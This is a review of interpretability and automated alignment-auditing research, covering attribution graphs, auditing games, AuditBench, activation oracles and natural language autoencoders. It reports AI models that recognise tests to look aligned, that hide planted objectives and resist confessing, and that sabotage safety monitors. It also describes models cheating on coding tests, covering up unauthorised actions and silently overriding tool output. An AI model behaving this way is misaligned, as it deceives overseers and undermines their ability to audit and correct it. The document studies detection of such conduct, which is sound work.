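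Automated circuit finding is also older than attribution graphs. Earlier programs looked for "component circuits", sets of large parts such as attention heads that a model needs for a task. They estimated how much disturbing each part would change the answer, and kept the parts with the largest effects. Michael Hanna, who has worked on the accuracy of these techniques and built a library for running them on modern open models, calls them robust and general. But they don't explain what the parts they identify represent. For the sentence about Mary and John that OpenAI used to demonstrate its debugger, such a program could list the attention heads involved, but a person would still have to work out what each one does. Hanna sees circuits made of features as the way to supply the missing meaning.

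In May 2025 Anthropic released a library by Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, both then on its fellowship programme, that generates attribution graphs for models whose weights are public. Graphs had become easier to generate than to read, and Anthropic also published some that its own researchers had not yet analysed, asking other people to look for interesting circuits in them.

Anthropic also filled a gap in the graphs. The first version copied the attention patterns from the original model, so it traced what information moved between tokens but not why. In one test, a model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already supplied. The word "National" appeared to have almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspected that it acted mainly through the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen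 and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of these patterns to the graphs.

Anthropic's more recent notes use connections between features for narrower purposes. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner reported in the May 2026 update that a feature's downstream connections predict whether adjusting it will change the model's behaviour. This could save researchers from trying features one at a time. In the October 2026 update, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. It finds intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessor, and does so without drawing a graph.

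Amodei gave no date for automating the search, so Anthropic has not missed a deadline. Still, these releases automate far more of the drawing and measuring than of the interpretation, which took most of the time. Better AI assistants might also strengthen the case for an alternative to attribution graphs, which is to guess how a model does something and test the guess with a simpler tool, such as a linear probe. Lindsey and colleagues argued that a graph is worth the upfront effort because good guesses are hard to come by. They also thought the guess-and-test approach would contribute more if AI systems proposed the hypotheses and ran the checks. If good guesses become easier to produce, there is less reason to build a graph first.

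### DeepMind gives up on the complete picture

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had moved over the previous year to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and using whatever method solves them.

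The team said it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, both its own and other people's, and listed several obstacles. Dictionaries of features still reconstruct activations with significant error, which shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one component of a model, others may compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled component did. A modern AI agent also samples text, calls tools and reads the results over many turns, so much of its reasoning happens over a long series of steps, not within a single pass through the network. Models built to be interpretable might avoid some of these problems, but the team saw no sign that they would become cheap enough at the frontier.

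Another, more positive reason was that models had started to do things safety researchers had previously only imagined, such as scheming or recognising when they were being tested, so the team could study these behaviours directly.

Its main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey looked for a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and got a good one from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting this "steering vector" while the model ran made it less aware of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

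Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector, despite the effort researchers had put into them. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this case and said it had influenced his thinking. The team itself pointed out that changing a model's activations can have side effects, so it is hard to be sure that the misbehaviour came from reduced awareness of the test rather than from those side effects.

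### A test for whether research is working

DeepMind's team thinks interpretability researchers fool themselves easily, and it wants an objective check on every project. A project begins with a "North Star", such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Future models aren't available, so the researchers pick a "proxy task" they can attempt now, such as suppressing that behavior in Sonnet 4.5. They try simple methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develop something more complicated only if those fail. The team allows curiosity-driven projects, but aims to limit the initial exploration to two weeks and then look for a task that would confirm any insight.

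A task qualifies only if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a badly chosen benchmark and still miss strategic deception entirely.

The team's own work on sparse autoencoders shows why it wants such a check. In 2024 it judged new designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The designs improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. The team felt it had learned little about that in the first six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. It learned much more from practical tasks, including the harmful-prompt tests in which linear probes outperformed its features.

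This is a sensible standard, although the word "pragmatic" slightly understates its merit. A proxy task can test understanding if that understanding leads to a prediction that could fail. For instance, if researchers think a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The California swap in Anthropic's Dallas experiment would pass the same test.

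The team called reverse-engineering one bet among several and could not rule out that it would succeed with more time and money. It thought the next researcher to join the field would do more good working on practical problems, but it did not say that everyone should stop reverse-engineering. It also wanted ambitious projects to be judged by their performance on tasks rather than their reconstruction error, a proposal it expected to be more controversial.

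### The objections

Some readers thought the approach was too cautious. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important science usually comes from open-ended curiosity, and that its uses are almost impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone promised results within ten years. On this view, requiring every project to show a path to impact will filter out the work most likely to solve the problem.

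Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people expect such work to reduce the risk from AI substantially. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the research that created the risk. One long-standing sceptic of interpretability welcomed the team's openness but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed researchers for deferring too much to Chris Olah.

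*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum essay from 2026, makes a narrower and more troubling objection. Interpretability takes extra work, because researchers have to build and run tools that work on a model's internals, but pragmatic projects compete with black-box methods that don't need those tools. The projects that survive are those that beat the baseline on some measure, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The essay argues that researchers should choose between understanding models and improving measured performance, because when a field pursues both, the measurable goal takes over.

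DeepMind's team would probably answer that it can choose tasks that measure understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. This only partly meets the objection, because someone already knows the answer to such a task and can mark the attempt. Reverse-engineering originally appealed to researchers because it might reveal problems nobody had thought to plant, and no proxy task can directly measure how many of those a method has missed. The disagreement therefore depends on whether success with known problems carries over to unknown ones. Nobody has good evidence about that yet, and an attribution graph that explains a quarter of prompts wouldn't settle it.

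### Anthropic changes its priorities

Jack Lindsey announced the Anthropic team's own change on 3 December 2026, almost exactly a year after DeepMind's. He had been a lead author on the circuit-tracing papers and had led the work on Sonnet 4.5. According to Lindsey, the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also continuing some basic science by studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

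Lindsey puts reasons about demand first. One is that monitors that read a model's outputs and reasoning may be becoming less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey cites a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. The team therefore wants white-box monitors that can catch misbehaviour the model never puts into words.

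Another is the number of incidents that Anthropic has to explain. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The public will want to know why. The answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation prompted the action. Lindsey sees these as natural questions for interpretability. The team has put significant effort into investigating such incidents, including one during cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

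The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so a model may behave well in situations similar to its training and differently elsewhere. Behavioural tests can reveal this only in situations that someone thinks to test. If researchers could see what a model had learned, they might be able to predict where its training would fail to generalize.

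### Did the aim fail, or did something more urgent come up?

Technical failure is a large part of why DeepMind turned away from full reverse-engineering. The team said it was disappointed and listed obstacles that more effort had not removed. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Even so, the team now thinks the best argument for its new approach is that it seems to work.

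Anthropic's case looks more like urgent work displacing long-term research. Its models have attacked real systems, so it needs explanations now, and a research programme that might succeed in ten years can't provide them. Lindsey and colleagues had also described their transcoders in 2025 as a stepping stone they expected to replace, so moving on from them was not in itself an admission of failure.

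The older research probably gave way to urgent work because it was advancing too slowly to help with that work. An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token, usually after a short prompt, while an agent's transcript can contain many thousands of tokens. If these graphs could explain why an agent had concealed what it had done, a run of incidents would have been a reason to make many more of them. Anthropic's researchers still use sparse autoencoder features in investigations, but mostly to find leads.

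Neither decision shows that full reverse-engineering is impossible, and some researchers are still pursuing it with different units of analysis. *Reverse engineering*, part of an online review of the field's work in 2025, lists several papers by Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and others on parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. The neuron studies of autumn 2026 may also make the job easier than it looked when DeepMind's team gave it up.

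The change alters what the labs need from automation. OpenAI originally automated interpretability to explain every neuron in a model. A team that wants to know why a model did one alarming thing has less use for a description of every part. It needs an AI system that can form a hypothesis, choose a tool and check whether the hypothesis is right.

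## Claude agents that audit other models

In March 2025, before it had an auditing agent, Anthropic published the results of an "auditing game" that could be used to test one. In the game, some researchers train a model to have a hidden problem, and others, who don't know what the problem is, try to find it. People played first, and in July 2025 Anthropic reported how Claude had done.

### The game people played

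For the game, Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the secret objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when it knew users would dislike the result. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier*, Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then used chat transcripts to train the model to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned something more general than the 47 behaviors it was trained on.

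According to the documents, reward models also give very low scores to answers that admit flaws in this kind of training. A model that pursues high scores therefore has a reason to hide its objective. Anthropic reinforced this behavior with further training.

Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. Two of the successful teams could use sparse autoencoders and quickly found features related to reward-model bias. The third had no sparse autoencoders but could search the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find the objective.

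Features were therefore helpful but not necessary. They might also be less helpful in a real audit, because here the feature dictionary was trained on text that included the invented documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools helped in this game by letting auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. A problem that arises by accident may have no such documents to trace it to.

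In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with an ordinary feature dictionary. Talking to the model revealed almost nothing about its objective. One feature was active whenever the model exploited a bias, for example by recommending a film or quoting a country's population for no reason. But in the original Llama the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor reading its label could easily have overlooked it. The researchers did not know whether the feature would have helped a team win the auditing game.

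People can play an auditing game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game with one team of auditors and ten models, and could not estimate how often their methods would detect a problem. AI agents can start again without knowing the answer as many times as researchers like.

### What the investigator agent does

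Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, introduced three AI agents that audit another model for hidden problems by running their own tests and tools. One of them, the "investigator", played the same auditing game as the human teams.

The agent starts with a short brief to find the root cause of a deliberate flaw in the target model and the behaviours that stem from it. The agent can chat with the target, change its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), write the first words of its answers or give it raw text to continue. It can also search the training data by keyword or meaning and look up which features are active on a prompt. Because an investigation can take hundreds of steps, the agent records its hypotheses and findings in a file.

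In Anthropic's example, the agent used interpretability features to form the hypothesis that the target recommends bottled water too often. It then tested the hypothesis in conversation and confirmed it when the target recommended bottled water.

Anthropic also published the full record of a 780-turn run that relied on data searches instead of features. By turn 30 the agent suspected a commercial bias. At turn 126 it searched the training data, found more than 175 matches for the odd behaviour, and came across an invented Oxford study of reward models. By turn 132 it had concluded that the model's behaviour came from fictional research, which was close to the truth.

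The agent then abandoned this explanation. Over the next 600 turns it saw the same habits in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, and reasoned that no research on reward models would cover such subjects. But a model that exploits its biases wherever it can will also do so in conversations about these subjects. The agent eventually concluded, with 95% confidence, that the cause was fabricated material on almost every area of knowledge. Its final report listed 139 behaviours, including a tendency to give several examples when one was enough, although Anthropic had planted only 52 biases.

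To win the game, the agent has to identify the single motive behind the behaviour, not produce a long list. It did so in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Anthropic found that feature readouts and searching the data by meaning were key to winning. The main weakness it described was the agent's tendency to fix on early hypotheses. The agent also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation, in ways that a person wouldn't. Anthropic warned that the results might be unrepresentative because it had developed the agent on the same game it used for testing.

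### Why ten runs beat one, and by how much

Anthropic raised the success rate to 42% by running many investigators in parallel and having another agent combine their findings. Each run starts afresh, so an investigator that fixates on a bad first guess can't mislead the others.

If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is:

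1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

According to Boyer's reading-group notes (2025), the combining agent started from ten reports. If each run had a 13% chance of success, at least one of ten independent runs would succeed 75% of the time. The actual figure was 42%, about what four independent runs would give.

Part of the shortfall may come from the combining agent, which has to recognise a correct report among several confident wrong ones. The runs also use the same model, instructions and tools, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

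Suppose the agent has a blind spot that covers half of all hidden problems. No run ever finds these, while each run has a 26% chance of finding any of the others. A single run still succeeds 13% of the time on average, but extra runs are worth much less:

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one success, independent runs | Chance of at least one success, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
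| 4 | 43% | 35% |
| 10 | 75% | 48% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 50% |

With the blind spot, no number of runs gets past 50%. Because these figures are invented and Anthropic's 42% comes from a single target model, the example doesn't explain that result. But it shows why a developer can't make an audit reliable just by running more copies of the same auditor. Using different models or giving the agents different tools might help more.

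### Two more agents, and a problem with summaries

Anthropic's second agent, the evaluation agent, has an easier task. It designs, codes and runs a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes, such as flattering users. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third is a red-teaming agent, which looks for problems without being told what kind. It holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic had built it for the pre-release assessment of Claude 4, where it also found behaviour that nobody had planted. But a person has to read the many suspicious transcripts it produces.

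In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. One of them, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. The researchers mixed these three with two harmless versions and ran a lighter form of Anthropic's usual audit, in which an automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

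The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. It had nearly always flagged sabotage in the individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them, many of which showed other, milder misbehaviour. The investigator had the opposite problem.

Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent would have succeeded alone if the saboteurs had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less than even the harmless versions. But they had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. A model that did so, or that recognised the audit as a test, would be harder for both the agent and the person to catch.

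### AuditBench

Anthropic's 2025 results rested on very few target models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in many conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

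The researchers planted each behaviour by training Llama 3.3 70B either on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method trains the model on examples of good evasions, and the stronger one also penalises confessions. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of hiding it gives four models for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 in total. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method cut the confession rate of the document-trained models from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

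The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name up to ten possible hidden behaviours, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers tried 13 set-ups and ran each one 16 times on each target, for more than 11,000 runs in all.

The extra black-box tools mostly served to get the target out of its assistant role. "Prefilling" supplies the first words of the target's answer. "User sampling" has it write the user's next message instead of its own. "Text completion" gives it raw text to continue, outside any conversation. The researchers also made assisted versions of these three tools, in which a helper model writes a batch of varied prompts, runs them all and gives the results to the investigator.

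| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of those three, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and a steering vector meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

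These rates are not comparable with the 13% from 2025, since allowing ten guesses is much more lenient than requiring one explanation of a model's motive. The test also includes no clean models, and the investigator starts from the premise that there is something to find, so the results don't show how often it would flag a clean model.

The investigator also has blind spots that the averages don't show, like the one in the invented example. With chat alone, it detected a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one version of that model. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Across all tools, it was 51.3% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger kind.

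### Good tools that agents waste

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool without an investigator, by having a model judge whether its output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this check often made no difference when an agent had them. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents did use a good tool, they often called it only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. With prefilling, they tended to supply words the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model fixed much of this by doing the work for them, which explains why the same technique scored 35% in one form and over 50% in another.

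A tool can also distract the investigator. Investigators that read Petri's summaries asked the target only about a third as many questions of their own, and in half of these runs they used the questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with one behaviour, deference to users who are wrong, which the investigator found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, down from 60. The honesty vector did the most harm, because it led models to admit to misdeeds they hadn't committed.

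The hardest step was getting from a clue to the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong clue, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Some of this must be because the investigator was a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and a current frontier model would probably at least use its tools. It is less clear that a stronger model would get more out of the noisy feature lists, which the researchers had already filtered heavily to make them usable.

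### Does looking inside beat asking?

On AuditBench, white-box tools usually didn't help. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the document-trained models with mild training against confession. They made almost no difference on the conversation-trained models with the same mild training, and they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on the models with stronger training against confession. This is discouraging, since models that hide their behaviour are the main reason for wanting white-box methods.

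Interpretability tools helped in some individual cases. Sparse autoencoder features raised detection of the hostility to AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, by showing that concepts related to AI governance were active on unrelated prompts. "Activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised detection to 14 runs. But assisted prefilling and assisted text completion, which don't need access to activations, each raised it to 15.

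*Pando* offers a cleaner test of when access to a model's internals should matter. A white-box tool can seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question, so Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled what their models would say about themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, a model might violate a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above a threshold. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident false one. An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

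Asking the models worked at least as well as any white-box method when they explained themselves truthfully. When their explanations were missing or false, the best white-box tools, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision, improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these two methods mostly reveal what the input contains, such as logging being off, rather than whether the model's decision depends on it. An automated research loop ran 78 experiments over about a day to find a better method and found only modest gains.

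These models had 2 billion parameters and followed artificial rules, so the effect sizes may not carry over. But the pattern helps explain several other results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) had an agent look for planted biases in medical models. Using conversation alone, the agent did much better on models that put their bias into words than on those that didn't. White-box tools helped it find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made the agent worse at finding age bias.

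Anthropic reran its original auditing game in May 2026 without giving the auditor access to the training data. The auditor won less than 3% of the time with the older interpretability tools and 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. White-box tools can therefore outperform conversation with the model, but only if the tool suits the problem. Much of the early success of features depended on having the right documents to search.

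### Are planted problems too easy?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems that researchers planted deliberately, usually by training a finished model on a narrow set of material. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that such training leaves obvious marks. They compared 33 models with their originals on the first few tokens of random web text, and the average difference in activations was often enough to identify the subject of the training. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking leaned towards words like "culinary" even on text unrelated to food.

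An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Few auditors of a real model could expect similar results. A flaw that develops gradually during training on all kinds of text may leave no such trace.

Researchers plant problems in models because they can't score an audit without knowing the right answer, but they can make those problems more realistic. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training removed most of the traces that such training leaves, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. AuditBench's four kinds of training serve a similar purpose, since a tool that works on only one of them may be exploiting a quirk of that training method.

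Zhong and colleagues add that failures on artificial models are still informative, because a tool that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to find a subtle natural one. This seems right, and it means the objection weakens the good results more than the bad ones. The 42% in Anthropic's game may well overstate performance in real audits, but the weak results for features on AuditBench are harder to dismiss.

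In some ways, however, planted problems may be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's models were trained to resist questions, whereas a natural flaw such as flattery may be in plain view. Some planted problems may also be too faint for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the benchmark's smaller models, built on Qwen3-14B, and only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour. An agent shouldn't be marked down for missing a behaviour the model barely has. AuditBench's main results use the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviours more often than the original Llama in the AuditBench researchers' own tests.

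*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available check on natural behaviour. The researchers' agents searched ordinary transcripts for surprising behaviour, such as a coding error, and then edited the prompt to see what made it go away. Renaming some misleading parameters, for example, might prevent the error. Because the researchers ran each edit and measured the result, they had correct answers to check against without planting any behaviour.

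The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent could read the transcript, and in some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none helped here, even after the researchers tried several ways to get the agent to use them better. The tools usually described the prompt feature and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

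Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of these behaviours were simple mistakes, and that a model deceiving a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly. Anthropic also uses the tools to investigate questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model knew it was breaking a rule. But finding that a model thought its action was legitimate is reassuring mainly because it implies that the model would otherwise have held back. The researchers recommend treating the tools' output on such claims as suggestive until it has been tested by experiment.

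## Translating a model's internal states into text

Two of the tools in Karvonen and colleagues' prompt-editing experiments, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, describe activations in plain English. With a feature dictionary or an attribution graph, a person or an agent still has to work out what the active features mean together. The newer tools use a trained language model for that step, so an auditor can read the result directly, which saves time but makes mistakes harder to spot.

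### Asking a model about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, for three open models and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A prompt for the oracle consists of the number of the layer that the activations come from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question, such as whether a film review is positive. Early in the oracle's own processing, the researchers add each activation to the oracle's running state at the matching placeholder:

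h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's state at the placeholder, and v is the activation from the model under study. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from any layer enter the oracle at a similar scale.

The training set had about a million examples. In some, a model had been told to behave in a certain way, such as acting like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about the model's tone or manner. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle received up to 20 consecutive activations and had to predict the words just before or after them. Researchers can generate examples of this last kind from any text without labelling it.

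The tests were harder because the answers weren't in the text. Other researchers had trained 20 models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the team taught models facts about invented people, then gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked for the person's favourite food or sport. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without training. The models that had learned the facts got over 80% right when asked directly, so either the oracles missed most of this knowledge or the activations didn't contain it.

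Oracles are not trained to express uncertainty, so they often guess. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post, describes a test in which an oracle had to predict which of two answers a model was about to give. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also made up answers to arithmetic problems. An oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that text, which a monitor could read directly. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and proposes better conversational training data and input from several layers.

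The auditor's question can also cause problems. Asking whether a model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer, and the auditor has to think of that possibility first. A natural language autoencoder avoids both problems because it receives no question.

### From an activation to text and back

Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method while on Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic published it in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapt two copies of the model under study. The "verbaliser" receives one activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short passages about it. The "reconstructor" reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction error:

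loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

In this formula h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The denominator is the error from guessing the average activation, h̄, every time. If that error is 0.5 and the pair's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

A fresh copy of a model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training on these descriptions brought the score to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for explanations that led to a close reconstruction and penalised it for drifting too far from its original style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learned from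 the same explanations. The finished pairs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Researchers can use this procedure on activations whose content nobody knows, because it doesn't require a person to supply correct answers. But without those answers, it can't directly penalise a false explanation.

### Why a false explanation can score well

The loss measures how far the reconstructed activation is from the original, not whether the explanation is true. Suppose an activation comes from a passage about the Korean king Jungjong. To use invented numbers, the explanation "a historical text" might give an error of 0.4, and "a chronicle about the Korean king Sejong" an error of 0.2. The second explanation names the wrong king, but training favours it over the vaguer true one because it produces a much closer reconstruction.

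*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a similar point about a model's purposes. In its example, an explanation links an activation to words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to reconstruct the activation, the claim an auditor would care about, that the model is softening bad news, could be false without increasing the reconstruction error.

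Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and they looked for several ways this could go wrong. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, which suggests that the verbaliser and reconstructor hadn't developed a private code. The verbaliser did quote some sentences from the original text, but its explanations are too short to reproduce a long context.

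Invented details were a problem and stayed about as common throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more reliable if it recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. These tests covered only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, and nobody could test claims about the model's reasoning in the same way.

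Tests of publicly released autoencoders support the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a reconstructor to judge each explanation against the real activation, which a human reader can't do. The reconstructor ranked the right explanation above explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. There were only 35 of these comparisons, so that is not clearly better than guessing. The real figure could be somewhat better, because the test assumes that the original explanations were true, and they often get some details wrong.

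*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto also found private codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial models. This shows that such codes can develop, though neither Anthropic nor Denamganaï found them in full-size models.

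### Five prediction tasks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks to test whether lower error made the explanations more informative. In each task, they knew what an activation should contain, and a grader had to predict something about the text or the model's behaviour from the explanations alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes one task, in which the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a mark next to one option. The mark is always next to the right answer or always next to a wrong one, and the explanation should reveal which. Another task concerned sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

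Results improved during training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The Opus autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction score of the three but did best on four of the five tasks, so a higher reconstruction score doesn't reliably indicate a more useful autoencoder. The team also points out that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results don't show that an autoencoder is needed to get the answers.

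### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

The best evidence that the method is useful comes from a fault nobody had planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian well before it began to answer. The user had mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the explanations before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

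The team then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In each one, the explanations kept naming the language the model would later use and almost never named another foreign language. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found such examples. Only retraining without them could prove that they were the cause, but few people would have thought to look for them after reading the transcripts alone.

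In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. That conclusion depends more on how the researchers read the explanations.

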